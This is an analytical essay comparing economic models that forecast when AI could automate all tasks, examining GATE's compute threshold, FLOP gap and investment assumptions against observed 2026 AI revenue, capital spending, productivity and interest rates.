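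Epoch AI considers values of λ up to 1 possible. A λ of 1 would mean that two research teams working in parallel make twice the progress of one, with no duplicated work and no competition for scarce staff. This seems unlikely for human researchers, though λ would probably be higher than 0.14 if AI did the research.

Ideas for improving hardware get harder to find only slowly. Better chips contribute less than better software mainly because hardware is initially improving more slowly.

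The launch post for *GATE* claims that even with modest returns to hardware and software research, the world can assemble enough effective compute to automate most tasks within two decades. The arithmetic supports this, but automating most tasks takes much less compute than automating all of them. Automating half takes a training run of about 10^30.7, 3.3 orders of magnitude smaller than the run for full automation.

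The claim may hold even at the highest threshold, 10^41. Automating half of all tasks would then require a run of 10^33.8, slightly smaller than the run needed for full automation at the default threshold. Reaching that halfway point would take about 15 years at $3 trillion of final chip spending, though the remaining tasks could take several decades more.

### The FLOP gap

Epoch AI sets the FLOP gap at 55% of the distance between the largest initial run and the threshold, and allows values from 40% to 80%. Changing it leaves the threshold where it is but moves the point at which automation begins:

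| FLOP gap | Capability at which automation starts to rise | Further tasks automated by each tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 10^32.2 | 21% |
| 55% | 10^30.6 | 15% |
| 80% | 10^27.9 | 10% |

At 80%, automation has already begun when the simulation starts, and AI can do about 13% of tasks instead of 10%. At 40%, even a run using all existing chips for a year falls 1.7 orders of magnitude short of the point where AI takes on new tasks. Epoch AI bases the 40% on the views of researchers who expect AI to go from insignificant to automating half the economy with only about two orders of magnitude more compute.

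The FLOP gap can therefore greatly change economic growth over the next decade while barely changing the date of full automation. A wider gap affects that date only by raising output earlier, which can pay for more chips and research. A planner who already foresees full automation needs those early gains less than a company that can spend only what it earns.

The effect should be stronger in Davidson's model, where investment speeds up once AI could readily do 6% of cognitive tasks. With the same threshold, a wider gap makes investment speed up earlier, so full automation should come sooner even though the transition takes longer. A narrow gap delays the increase in investment, so full automation can come late even though the transition is short.

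GATE also sets the FLOP gap as a percentage of the distance to the threshold. Raising the threshold by one order of magnitude therefore raises the FLOP needed to start automation by 0.45 orders of magnitude and widens the gap by 0.55. A user who changes only the threshold also changes how gradual automation is.

### Substitution and patience

The substitution parameter ρ and the discount rate affect the date of full automation by changing how much people can or want to invest. They don't change how much compute full automation takes.

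A lower ρ reduces the output gained from partial automation, which delayed full automation by two to nine years in the invented economy.

A higher discount rate discourages investment, but moving it to 3% or 7%, the ends of GATE's range, changes the required return by only two percentage points. The constant η, which controls how quickly an extra dollar loses value as people get richer, has a much larger range:

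| η | Required return if consumption per person grows by 2% a year | Required return if it grows by 20% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7% | 25% |
| 1.45 (default) | 8% | 34% |
| 6 | 17% | 125% |

With η at 6, a planner who expected a boom would invest little in hastening it, because the people who benefited would already be rich. η therefore affects investment more than the discount rate does, although it gets less attention.

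Even large changes in investment have limited effects on the date. Cutting the final year's chip spending from $3 trillion to $0.3 trillion delays full automation by about five years in the arithmetic above. Raising the threshold by one order of magnitude, a small part of Epoch AI's range for it, has roughly the same effect.

These estimates change one assumption at a time, but some combinations matter more than the individual changes suggest. For example, the software ceiling hardly affects the date if the threshold is 10^33, because software then has to contribute only about one order of magnitude. If the threshold is 10^41, a low ceiling could delay full automation indefinitely.

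### What Davidson's simulations add

Davidson's 10,000 simulations vary all the settings of his own model at once. *Monte Carlo analysis*, the page that presents their results, gives separate figures for the period before AI has much effect and the transition that follows:

| | 10th percentile | Median | 80th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year of the wake-up | 2026 | 2036 | 2055 |
| Year AI can do 20% of tasks | 2027 | 2038 | 2058 |
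| Year AI can do all tasks | 2029 | 2043 | 2070 |
| Years from 20% to all tasks | 0.8 | 2.9 | 7.6 |

The year in which AI can do 20% of tasks varies by 31 years between the 10th and 80th percentiles, while the length of the transition varies by only about seven. Most of the uncertainty about the date of full automation in this model is therefore about when the transition starts. This fits the large effect of the threshold in GATE, but the threshold may not be the cause, because the early period also depends on how fast people invest and how quickly chips and software improve.

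Epoch AI also published a more aggressive set of runs that differed only in assuming lower training requirements. It based its separate ranking of parameters on a sensitivity analysis that it described as superficial.

Lowering the median training requirement to 10^31 brought Davidson's median date forward by about two years for each order of magnitude. It also shortened the transition. With the lower requirement, Davidson gives a 70% chance in *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* that the transition would take less than three years, and a 40% chance that it would take less than one. In the original simulations, about half of the transitions took less than three years, and fewer than a fifth took less than one.

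### How good is the threshold?

The amount of computation needed for full automation is the most influential number in GATE and one of the least certain. Its central value and range both come from Cotra's comparisons with the brain and evolution. These comparisons allow an estimate even though nobody can observe a system that does every task, but they rely on guesses about how efficiently engineers can reproduce what evolution produced.

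The units are also a problem. Davidson expresses his similar requirement of 10^36 in operations using 2020 algorithms, whereas GATE measures effective compute relative to software at the start of 2025. *GATE* takes its threshold from Cotra's study and describes no adjustment for the years in between. It cites past software progress of 0.4 orders of magnitude a year, and five years at that rate would lower the threshold by two orders of magnitude. In the arithmetic above, this would cut the wait for full automation from 15 years to between seven and eight. The correction would be smaller if the estimate referred to the 2022 algorithms mentioned in *Monte Carlo analysis*.

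Forecasters have since tried to base the compute requirement on what AI can already do. Later users of Davidson's model lowered it from 10^36 to about 10^32, reasoning that AI could already do between 1% and 10% of AI research tasks. Together with faster growth in effective compute, this moved the model's date for full automation to around 2030. The AI Futures Project's estimate for an automated coder also starts from observed trends. Both methods use newer evidence than the brain comparisons, but they assume that progress on today's tasks shows how much compute the hardest tasks will take.

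If the threshold in GATE were much lower, at 10^32, full automation would look surprisingly close. The necessary training run would take 10^29.5 operations with software no better than in early 2025. About ten million H100 chips could perform it in a year, and companies had sold the equivalent of 15 million by early 2026. No single developer has access to anywhere near ten million, and such a large run would also face communication delays that GATE leaves out. Still, the main obstacle would be bringing enough chips together rather than inventing or making better ones.

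A low threshold should also have visible effects much earlier. With a threshold of 10^32 and the default FLOP gap, AI would start taking on new tasks once the largest training run had slightly more than doubled. With 10^33, the planner could automate 44% of tasks in the first year just by moving existing chips into training. Checking predictions like these against what larger systems can do would be a better way to choose a threshold than making another estimate of the brain's computing power.

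A finite threshold rules out the possibility that some tasks stay beyond AI however much compute it has. GATE's default settings guarantee that full automation is possible and leave only its date open. Even with a threshold of 10^41, chips worth about $300 billion would be enough once hardware and software had reached their default ceilings. If both ceilings were at the bottom of their ranges, reaching the same threshold would take chips worth about $6 quadrillion, more than 50 years of today's world output.

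Users can also cap the share of tasks that AI can ever do at, say, 80%. Epoch AI reports that if the cap is high enough, the economy behaves much as it would without one until AI reaches it. With any cap below 100%, full automation never arrives. The brain shows that a physical system can learn to do human work, but it doesn't show that today's training methods could do so with enough chips.

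## Should a model assume the date of AGI or derive it?

The compute threshold for full automation is so uncertain that some economists leave it out and build conditional scenario models, which assume a date for full automation. They usually call this milestone artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do every task people can do.

### Two dates from Geoffrey Hinton

Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, order tasks by how much computation a machine needs for them. Machines can do every task below a frontier, and only people can do the rest. The frontier advances at a constant percentage rate, much as chips have improved under Moore's law. Households decide how much to save, and their savings pay for machines, but saving more doesn't move the frontier faster.

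In Korinek and Suh's model, the date of AGI depends on how complex human work can be. If there is no limit, people always keep some tasks and AGI never arrives. If there is a limit, which would make sense because the brain's computing capacity is finite, automation eventually reaches even the most complex tasks. Korinek and Suh set the limit so that this happens after either 5 or 20 years, numbers they took from the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton's May 2023 estimate that AGI might be 5 to 20 years away.

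Machines do 61% of tasks at the start of the simulations. In the AGI scenarios, they take over the rest at a constant rate, about two percentage points a year in the slower scenario and eight in the faster one.

| Scenario | Tasks left to people | Output | Wages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | Shrink by 1% a year forever | Grows by about 2% a year | Rise nearly as fast as output |
| Baseline AGI | None after 20 years | Growth reaches 18% a year | Rise slightly, then collapse before year 20 |
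| Aggressive AGI | None after 5 years | Growth reaches 18% a year sooner | Collapse after about 3 years |
| Bout of automation | Many disappear quickly, but some always remain | Grows fast at first, then more slowly | Collapse early and recover from about year 9 |

Growth ends up the same in both AGI scenarios, so the date determines when the boom starts but not how strong it becomes. The long-run rate comes from a short formula:

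growth = (output per unit of capital − discount rate − wear) ÷ η = (0.5 − 0.04 − 0.1) ÷ 2 = 18%

As in GATE, η measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value as people get richer. The 0.5 is what each unit of capital produces in a year once machines can do everything. If it were 0.3, growth would be only 8%. The forecast of a boom therefore depends heavily on this number, which is unrelated to AI timelines.

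### Why wages fall before AGI

In both AGI scenarios, wages collapse while some work still needs people. The economy starts with 4.6 units of capital per worker, and one unit does as much of an automated task as one person. Suppose machines can do 82% of tasks. Spreading 4.6 machines over those tasks, and one worker over the other 18%, puts the same amount of labour on every task. People are then no scarcer than machines and can't earn more than machines do. In general, this happens when

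share of tasks machines can do = machines ÷ (machines + workers)

The elasticity of substitution doesn't affect this point. With Korinek and Suh's parameter values, the wage falls to just over a third of its starting level and stays there.

In this model, AGI is a poor marker of when the economy changes. If nobody built any new machines, output would rise by 31% as automation went from 61% to 82% of tasks, but automating the remaining 18% would add nothing. Further growth would have to come from building machines. In the aggressive scenario, wages collapse about two years before AGI.

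Wages can keep rising if people build machines fast enough. When human work has no maximum complexity, wages grow fastest if machines take over 9% of the remaining tasks each year, and they collapse if the rate exceeds 18%. Korinek and Suh use this result to study a government that slows automation to protect wages. In the 20-year scenario, the government does nothing until about year 14 and then holds automation back. Wages keep growing, but the economy eventually produces only a small fraction of what it could have.

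Two extensions change the outlook without changing the frontier. If natural resources have a 10% share of output, wages in the business-as-usual scenario peak after about 10 years, and labour stops being scarcer than capital after 25, even though machines never learn every task. If machines can also do research, growth can explode. The condition is

share of research tasks automated > β × share of production tasks left to people

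where β is how strongly ideas get harder to find. With β at 1, automating 30% of research and 80% of production would be enough. This condition assumes an elasticity of one between tasks, which removes most of the bottleneck that people would otherwise create. In one simulation output becomes infinite shortly after year 10. The economy determines that date, but only because the modellers had already fixed how fast the frontier moves.

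### Choosing the payoff and solving for investment

A modeller can also let a planner choose investment and assume what AI will achieve. *AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows* does this in two scenarios, one in which AI affects growth about as much as earlier information and communications technology (ICT) did, and one in which its effect is comparable to that of an industrial revolution. The paper's parameters were chosen to produce growth rates that fit these descriptions.

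The next table assumes that climate policy stays weak, except in the row with a 2°C limit on warming.

| In 2100 | DICE without the AI scenarios | ICT-like AI | Industrial-revolution-like AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth of output per person, before climate damage | 1.8% | 2.1% | 4.1% |
| Yearly emissions, billion tonnes of CO2 | 62 | 76 | 111 |
| Warming | 3.4°C | 3.5°C | 4.2°C |
| Best share of output to invest in AI | – | 3.3% | 5.1% |
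| The same share with a 2°C limit | – | 3.7% | 12.7% |

The main finding is that AI causes more warming than it prevents. With weak climate policy, the damage cancels about a fifth of AI's economic gains in the ICT-like scenario and a quarter in the other. Limiting emissions makes AI investment more attractive, because a hotter climate would reduce what AI capital earns.

In this model, AI does little to make clean energy cheaper, so the finding is less reliable for a world where AI speeds up all research. To cancel its own emissions, AI would have to cut the carbon intensity of the economy by about 28% in the ICT-like scenario and 90% in the other. A 28% cut seems possible if AI helps energy research, but a 90% cut would require changing almost the entire energy supply.

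When the model leaves out climate damage, the best AI investment rate falls at first and rises much later. Its starting level differs greatly between scenarios. The paper gives spending on emission cuts and rounded ratios of that spending to AI investment. Together, these imply AI investment in 2025 of about $4 trillion in the ICT-like scenario and about $20 trillion in the other.

GATE's planner spends $25 trillion in its first year, so in two quite different models an enormous payoff justifies enormous immediate spending. Only the payoff differs between the two climate scenarios, so the $4 trillion figure shows that the size of the assumed payoff explains much of this spending.

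This model has no date for AGI. Automation raises capital's share of income towards a ceiling, and people permanently keep part of the work. In its sensitivity analysis, the choice between the two scenarios affects warming and the balance of investment more than uncertainty about AI's emissions does. A planner can find the best response to a scenario, but that response depends largely on which scenario is chosen.

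### A frontier that moves as data build up

In Farboodi, Koh and Xia (2026), in *Data-Driven Automation*, the economy itself moves the frontier. Machines become better at a task as data about it accumulate:

productivity of machines at a task = constant × (data on the task)^η

In this formula, η is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how useful additional data are. People and machines both produce data about a task by doing it. Companies switch to machines when that becomes cheaper, so workers gradually generate the data that let machines replace them. Full automation here means that machines do all the work, which is stricter than being able to do it.

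If the amount of capital is fixed and tasks are complements, machines eventually take over almost everything, but the last tasks take very long. In the long run, the human share of tasks is proportional to

time^(−η ÷ (1 − η))

With η at 0.2, the value in the paper's illustrations, the exponent is −¼. The human share of tasks then halves each time the total time elapsed grows 16-fold. If people still did 4% of tasks after 10 years, they would do 2% after 160 years.

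Complementary tasks slow growth in GATE, but here they guarantee that automation is eventually complete. A task that machines do badly becomes a bottleneck, so more effort goes into it, which produces the missing data. If tasks were very easy to substitute for one another, companies could concentrate on those with plenty of data and leave the rest to people permanently. That can't happen if data from each task help, directly or through other tasks, with every other one. Even then, full automation can be delayed if data from coding mainly improve coding, because coding becomes so productive that it draws capital away from everything else.

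Allowing capital to accumulate changes the result. More output pays for more machines, the machines generate more data, and the data make every machine more productive. Farboodi and colleagues prove that output can then become infinite, and automation complete, within a finite time. Their proof assumes that all tasks are alike and that data from one task don't help with another.

The proof doesn't give a calendar year, and finite can still mean distant. Suppose machines already do all the work and never wear out, and people save a constant share of output. In the long run, data and capital grow in proportion, which gives

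years until output is infinite = (1 + η) ÷ (η × current growth rate)

With η at 0.2, the answer is 200 years if growth is 3% a year and 60 years if it is 10%. Turning these examples into a forecast would require measuring how much useful data exists for each task and how much more would help.

Farboodi and colleagues assume that AI developers have plenty of compute but are short of data, whereas GATE limits compute but not data. If both are scarce, each model probably automates tasks too quickly. In the data model, companies aren't paid for the ways their data help others, so when tasks are complements they put too little capital into tasks with little data. A planner would correct this and automate sooner than the market, which is a reason to distrust a planner's dates.

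### Does GATE really derive its date?

Korinek and Suh choose a date for AGI and calculate the maximum complexity that would produce it, while Epoch AI does the reverse. If compute grew at a constant rate, either choice could be converted into the other. The next table shows the conversion for growth of half an order of magnitude a year, starting from GATE's initial capability of about 10^28.2 effective FLOP, which includes longer inference.

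| Assumption | Threshold | Years to AGI |
|---|---|---|
| Hinton's shorter estimate | 10^30.7 | 5 |
| Bottom of GATE's range | 10^33 | 10 |
| GATE's default | 10^36.5 | 17 |
| Hinton's longer estimate | 10^38.2 | 20 |
| Top of GATE's range | 10^41 | 26 |

The two ranges overlap, and a threshold based on comparisons with the brain is not obviously more reliable than an experienced researcher's guess at a date. The threshold is easier to test, though, because developers learn something about it each time they train a larger system. The table also shows that the five-year scenario is extreme by GATE's standards, since AI would be able to do every task at almost the same capability where GATE's defaults have it only beginning to take on new ones.

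In GATE, higher spending on chips speeds up progress toward full automation and so brings its date forward, whereas no change in saving can move the date in Korinek and Suh's model. GATE therefore derives the date in a limited sense, but it assumes the threshold for full automation, which affects the date far more than spending does.

*GATE* lets users change the requirements for full automation, so its results also depend on an assumption, in this case a threshold instead of a date.

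The three models also differ in how they treat the possibility that full automation never comes. Korinek and Suh assume in each scenario whether it comes, and GATE's default settings guarantee that full automation is possible. Only Farboodi and colleagues derive whether it comes, based on how easily tasks replace one another and how useful additional data are.

### Which questions suit which model

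An assumed date works better for a finance ministry that wants to know how AGI would affect wages and tax revenue. The ministry can compare arrival in 2035 with arrival in 2045 without forecasting chip production, and a wrong forecast of progress in algorithms won't distort the economic results. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024), which also presents the four scenarios, concludes that policy should be able to adapt as events unfold because the scenarios differ so much.

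A model that assumes the date of AGI can't be used to test whether a tax on chips would delay it, because the date stays the same whatever the tax. It also leaves out the effect of expected profits. If investors became convinced that AGI was close, they would spend more and could bring it closer, while growing doubts could delay it. GATE includes this effect but probably exaggerates it, because its planner spends so much at the start.

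A model that assumes a date can also combine events that could not happen together. In Korinek and Suh's main model, the automation frontier advances without any spending, and existing capital can switch to a newly automated task at once. One of their extensions requires new capital for each new task, and wages then fall gradually as companies build it. That extension still includes no spending on the research or training runs that move the frontier.

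GATE can be used to check such scenarios. At its default threshold, even full automation in ten years would require spending more on chips in the final year than today's entire world output. Anyone who assumes AGI in five years must therefore believe that the threshold is much lower, that software will improve much faster, or that chip production can expand much more cheaply.

The drawback of deriving the date is that every uncertain assumption affects it. Detailed written scenarios have the same problem, including *AI 2027*, which follows a specific path from current AI to systems that improve themselves. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that supporters think such scenarios force critics to name the step they find implausible, while sceptics reply that a series of plausible steps can add up to an implausible whole. For example, a scenario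 with ten independent steps, each 90% likely, has only a 35% chance of coming true.

A model with adjustable settings depends less on any one set of assumptions than a single scenario does, because users can run it thousands of times with different values, as Davidson did. The wide range of dates he got is of little use for planning, but it shows how uncertain the date is given the evidence. A conditional model run for a single date hides that uncertainty unless users rerun it for many dates and decide how likely each one is.

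## Do the models fit observed investment, revenue and productivity?

Economists calibrate a model by choosing parameters that make it match known facts, so the model has to be tested against facts they did not use. Epoch AI set up GATE to match the world economy at the start of 2025, so only later data can test it.

### What Epoch AI measured, borrowed and guessed

The appendix to *GATE* gives the reasoning behind each default. The parameters fall into three groups:

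| Basis | Examples |
|---|---|
| Data on the quantity itself | World output, number of workers, chip prices, chip spending, largest training run |
| Estimates from another setting | Substitution between tasks, returns to research, wear of chips, time needed to expand chip production |
| Judgement | Threshold for full automation, FLOP gap, software ceiling, steepness of chip adjustment costs |

Even the figures in the first group vary in quality. Those for world output and the workforce come from the World Bank. The size of the largest training run is an estimate for Google's Gemini Ultra. The $200 billion for chip spending is annualized from the roughly $50 billion a quarter that major AI firms were spending in 2024.

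The estimates of research budgets are rougher. For hardware, Epoch AI started with Intel's research budget of $17.5 billion and assumed 100 firms, with the second spending half as much as Intel, the third a third as much, and so on. This gives about $90 billion, which it rounded up to $100 billion. For software, it assumed 50,000 researchers paid $100,000 each.

Epoch AI then chose the productivity constant A and the research constant θ to match output and the speed of research progress in the first year. For any value of λ, which measures how strongly progress responds to research spending, some θ gives the same starting speed, so the match with 2025 is no evidence that λ is right.

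Epoch AI inferred the initial automated share of 10% from computing's share of world output. The inference depends on how much compute replaces a worker, which Epoch AI considers uncertain by a factor of 100 in either direction. Varying that amount across its range in GATE's equations moves the inferred share from about 2.5% to about 25%. Epoch AI also cites a study by Acemoglu and Restrepo, which found that automation changed the task content of American production by about 10% between 1987 and 2017, but that study covers all kinds of machines, not just computers.

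### Predictions and outcomes

The table compares GATE's default results with the latest figures. GATE has no markets, so its figure for AI income is an estimate of what AI labour would earn if its owners were paid, for each unit, the value of the last unit supplied.

| | GATE's defaults | Observed or officially forecast |
|---|---|---|
| AI investment as a share of world output | 24% in 2025 | About 0.7% in 2026 |
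| World growth in 2027 | 23% | 3.4% |
| Yearly income from AI labour | $23 billion until AI can do new tasks | $108 billion at two companies |
| Adoption by firms | No delay | Fast growth among paying customers |
| Output per worker | Up by nearly 23% in 2027 | No widespread improvement yet |

The investment figure covers all capital spending by Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta. They spent about $250 billion in 2024 and expect to spend $720 billion to $740 billion in 2026 (Fitzgerald 2026, *Follow the CAPEX*). The figure includes some spending unrelated to AI and leaves out other companies, but even doubling it would leave a very large gap.

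Davidson's model, by contrast, underestimates investment growth. In the model, world spending on AI chips grows by about 25% a year after the "wake-up". The four companies' total capital spending has grown by about 70% a year since 2024.

Khaleej Times' *AI investment props up global growth, but war and debt threaten outlook* (2026) reports October forecasts from the International Monetary Fund (IMF) of 3.1% global growth in 2026 and 3.4% in 2027, after 3.5% in 2025. Most of this is ordinary growth that GATE leaves out, since the model has no technological progress outside AI.

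The IMF says AI is supporting growth, but mainly because companies are building data centres and buying equipment for them. In the first nine months of 2026, the four companies invested about $239 billion more than a year earlier, or roughly 0.3% of world output in those months. In GATE, the boom comes instead from the work AI does once the chips are running. The IMF expects the American economy to grow by 2.3% in both 2026 and 2027, closer to the starting rate in Jones and Tonetti's slower scenario (2.0%) than in their faster one (4.2%).

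GATE's growth forecast depends on its investment forecast, so the lack of a boom is only weak evidence against its automation equations. A fairer test is to run those equations with the compute the world has built. Growth of half an order of magnitude a year would raise capability from GATE's initial 10^28.2 effective FLOP to 10^29.2 by the end of 2026. Capability would not reach 10^30.6, the default threshold at which AI starts taking on new tasks, until late 2029.

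Until then, extra chips would only do more of the work that AI can already do, and the $23 billion a year would shrink as that work became more plentiful. Actual AI income has grown quickly. So with realistic investment, GATE's defaults seem to start automation too late, even though the full default simulation is far too fast. The comparison isn't exact, because some AI revenue replaces spending on search and older software.

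### Revenue, customers and productivity

Anthropic's revenue is the best documented, because the company published accounts before selling shares to the public. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses* reports revenue of $41 million in 2023, $386 million in 2024 and $4.6 billion in 2025. Revenue was $11.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026 and $17 billion in the third, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1*.

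Revenue grew 47% in the latest quarter, down from more than 140% in the quarter before. Four quarters at that rate would multiply revenue by 4.7, slightly below the five- to sevenfold yearly growth that the AI Futures Project expects for the leading developer. One quarter is too short to show a lasting slowdown.

OpenAI's revenue is less certain. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* relies on an unnamed source and notes that the two companies have calculated revenue differently. That quarterly figure equals $40 billion a year, but Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* reports annualised revenue of $50 billion at the end of November. OpenAI's annualised figure projects recent usage over a whole year, so it can be higher than the revenue in its accounts. The annualised figure had barely changed in two months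 and was nearly 20% below the company's plan.

The two companies' third-quarter revenue amounts to $108 billion a year, about 0.2% of the $50 trillion that the world pays its workers. AI would be doing about 0.2% of the world's paid work if it cost as much as people for the same work, and about 2% if it cost a tenth as much. Revenue alone is therefore not enough to determine how much work AI has taken over.

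GATE also assumes that organisations use AI as soon as it is worthwhile. Potlogea and Ho report that sceptics have criticised the model for leaving out the slow spread of new technology. Anthropic had more than 11,900 customers spending at least $100,000 a year in September 2026, up from just over 950 a year earlier, and existing customers had increased their spending about ninefold. OpenAI told investors that it had about 100 million paying customers, or 8.5% of its weekly users, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026). These figures show rapid adoption among customers but do not measure how many firms still do not use AI.

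National productivity shows little sign of the expected gains. Mint's *IMF raises India's growth forecast for FY27 and FY28* reports the IMF's view that AI investment is happening before widespread productivity improvements have appeared. Firms may need years to reorganise their work, so large gains could still come later.

Productivity at the AI companies is also hard to interpret. Anthropic's annual revenue per employee rose from $1.4 million to $6.6 million in a year. But its spending on computing exceeded half its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, so each employee was also using far more computing power.

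### Why investors spend so much less than the planner

GATE's planner spends $25 trillion in the first year, about 34 times what the four technology companies plan to spend in 2026. This difference in spending doesn't imply that the planner values AI 34 times as much as investors do.

In GATE, the cost of the last chip bought rises roughly with chip spending to the power ¾, so at 34 times today's spending the last chip costs about 14 times as much. The planner buys chips until the last one costs as much as it is worth. Investors would therefore choose today's spending if they counted about 7% of the value the planner counts. This assumes that nearly all the money buys chips and that a chip is worth the same at either level of spending. The figure is 6% to 10% across GATE's range for the steepness of adjustment costs.

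No single reason has to explain a reduction to 7%. Suppose investors expect to keep a quarter of the gains, give the planner's forecast a one-in-three chance of being right, and expect taxes to take 15%. Multiplying these gives

0.25 × 0.33 × 0.85 = 0.07

Each of the usual explanations can be checked against different evidence.

If investors expect to keep little of the gain, AI companies should earn thin profits while their customers become much more productive. OpenAI had an operating loss of $10.9 billion in the third quarter on $10 billion of revenue. Anthropic went from an operating profit in the second quarter to a small loss in the third (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). These losses fit the prediction, but customers have not shown large productivity gains so far, and companies that are expanding this fast often lose money even when they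 expect high profits later.

If investors doubt the technology, spending should rise after impressive results and fall after disappointing ones. Events in autumn 2026 give some support for this. The large technology companies lost nearly $900 billion of market value after reporting their financial results, according to Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*. OpenAI cut its latest funding round and target valuation, and its sales stalled after the lacklustre launch of a new model. Not all of the fall in share prices reflects doubts about AI, because slower growth in Google's search business also contributed.

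The financing explanation has become stronger over time. The Turkish article *Yapay zekâ için servet harcadılar! 9 ayda 497 milyar dolarlık yatırım* compares the four companies' investment with the cash from their operations:

| First nine months | Investment | Cash from operations | Cash left over |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $257 billion | $402 billion | $144 billion |
| 2026 | $497 billion | $498 billion | $1 billion |

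In 2025 the companies could have invested over 50% more without borrowing, so a shortage of money didn't limit their investment. By late 2026 they had almost no spare cash. Google and Meta had stopped buying back shares, and both planned to raise money by selling securities.

Yet all the cash in the table is tiny compared with $25 trillion. To spend that much, companies would need outside investors, who would provide the money only if they expected to get it back. Anthropic raised $81 billion in the largest public offering ever, so investors are willing to fund AI on a large scale. But they don't price AI companies as if full automation were near. Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) reports that Anthropic would have been worth about $1 trillion at the top of its proposed price range. OpenAI's latest financing valued it at $1.25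 trillion. Together, the two valuations are less than 5% of what the world pays its workers in a year. These prices fit either doubt about the technology or an expectation that most of the gains will go to customers.

Taxes and regulation would have to take about 93% of the gains to explain the gap on their own, which seems implausible. Investors who feared them should spend less in countries with stricter policies and react strongly to political news. Anthropic has agreed to about $900 billion of purchases and leases, mostly for computing, even though its chief executive has called for slower AI development. Much of that spending runs through 2045. Such long contracts suggest that the company considers a sudden ban less likely, but they don't show what taxes it expects to pay.

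The last explanation is that GATE overstates what the investment could achieve. Robots, training data or very large training runs could be harder to provide than the model assumes. If so, investment should stay well below the planner's level even after AI companies become highly profitable and investors stop doubting the technology. It would be more direct evidence if chip spending produced less new automation than GATE predicts. Epoch AI could already set investment in the model to its actual level and check whether the rest of the model reproduces AI revenue.

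### The interest-rate test

Interest rates provide a check that doesn't rely on the AI companies' accounts. The economists Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish argue that real interest rates (rates after inflation) should rise if people expect AI to cause very fast growth. People who expect to be much richer soon have less reason to save, so borrowers must offer them higher rates. Expecting AI to kill everyone has the same effect, because savings would then be useless.

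Chow and his co-authors compared real interest rates with growth expectations across countries and found that higher expected growth tends to go with higher rates. Because long-term rates were low at the time, they concluded that financial markets did not expect such a transformation soon.

In GATE, people also require higher returns when they expect consumption to grow faster. With the default settings, they would require a return of 34% if they expected consumption to grow by 20% a year. Long-term government bonds in rich countries yield far less, so their buyers don't expect GATE's default path.

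The level of interest rates is a poor guide to smaller probabilities, though. Even at ordinary growth of 2%, GATE's formula gives a rate of 7.9%, much more than safe government bonds pay. Because the formula overstates the level even without AI, only changes in rates are informative.

Those changes could be small. Take a bond that makes a single payment in 30 years. If AI has made everyone vastly richer by then, the payment will be worth almost nothing to them. With a probability p of that outcome, the bond's price falls by about the fraction p, and its yearly yield rises by

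−ln(1 − p) ÷ 30

A 50% chance of a boom would raise the yield by 2.3 percentage points, while a 20% chance would raise it by only 0.7. Government debt or fear of inflation can easily move long-term rates by that much. In October 2026 the IMF named rising bond yields as a risk to the economy, but yields could rise for several reasons, including heavy borrowing to build data centres, which raises rates even if the expected boom never comes.

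The test has other weaknesses. Workers who expect AI to take their jobs may save more, which lowers interest rates. If most of the gains go to a few people, everyone else has little reason to save less. Traders who expect a boom may also be unable to hold a losing bet against bonds for decades until it arrives. Low rates are therefore good evidence that a boom isn't widely expected, but weak evidence about whether one will happen.

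### Why today's data barely constrain the date

AI revenue suggests that AI has begun to automate new tasks, but only on a small scale. GATE can reproduce this if AI starts taking on new tasks at the end of 2026, when capability reaches 10^29.2. For each threshold in the next table, a FLOP gap within Epoch AI's range produces this start date.

The growth columns show how much the newly automated tasks could raise output during 2027 if capital stayed fixed, workers moved freely and digital workers were plentiful. Capability keeps growing by half an order of magnitude a year.

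| Threshold for full automation | FLOP gap that fits | Extra output in 2027 if ρ = −0.65 | Extra output in 2027 if ρ = −5 | Full automation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^33 | 52% | 26% | 12% | 2034 |
| 10^36.5 | 68% | 12% | 6% | 2041 |
| 10^41 | 77% | 7% | 3% | 2050 |

All six versions have the same past, so they fit the economy of 2026 equally well, although their dates for full automation differ by up to 16 years.

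A year of fast growth would rule out some combinations of assumptions but would not settle the date of full automation. For example, extra output of 12% would fit equally well with a low threshold and strong bottlenecks between tasks, which gives full automation in 2034, or with the default threshold and weaker bottlenecks, which gives 2041.

Counting newly automated tasks would test the model better than measuring output. In GATE, AI takes over about 12% of all tasks during 2027 with the lowest threshold and 6% with the default one, whatever the elasticity. Nobody yet has a reliable count for the whole economy. Even a perfect count would cover only the easier tasks at first, and GATE's date for full automation depends on a straight line drawn from those to the hardest ones.

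## What have economists and AI researchers made of these models?

Most published assessments of a whole model of this kind are of GATE. Epoch AI asked an economist and an AI safety researcher to review it, and published both reviews. The reviewers disagreed about whether the model's limits on AI were a strength or a serious fault.

### Golub and Greenblatt

Epoch AI published the economist Ben Golub's review in full. He expected GATE to become a benchmark, mainly because in it, better software improves every existing chip, while better hardware improves only new ones. Golub knew of no earlier economic model with this distinction and thought it central to how investment behaves. He also praised the model for including physical limits and bottlenecks between tasks, which he said technology leaders often ignore. He recommended publication and could imagine the paper appearing in a leading economics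 journal.

His only real disagreement was with the idea that AI lets people accumulate labour. Users start an AI system when they need it and stop it afterwards, so he thought that algorithms, software and specialised machines accumulate instead. This dispute is mostly about words, because on the AI side of GATE's equations only chips, software and training carry over from year to year, and they determine the number of digital workers.

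Golub questioned GATE's use of a constant substitution parameter, ρ, because he expected people and AI to work together differently as AI improves. He cited work by Ide and Talamàs and gave the example of AI that first does routine tasks for experienced professionals, which makes them more valuable. Later, the AI supervises or replaces them. He thought that letting ρ change over time, or differ across the economy, might overturn many of the model's qualitative predictions.

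He also asked for more discussion of new tasks, such as taking part in trials of drugs that AI has developed. GATE doesn't add tasks over time, so AI never has to automate work that didn't exist at the start.

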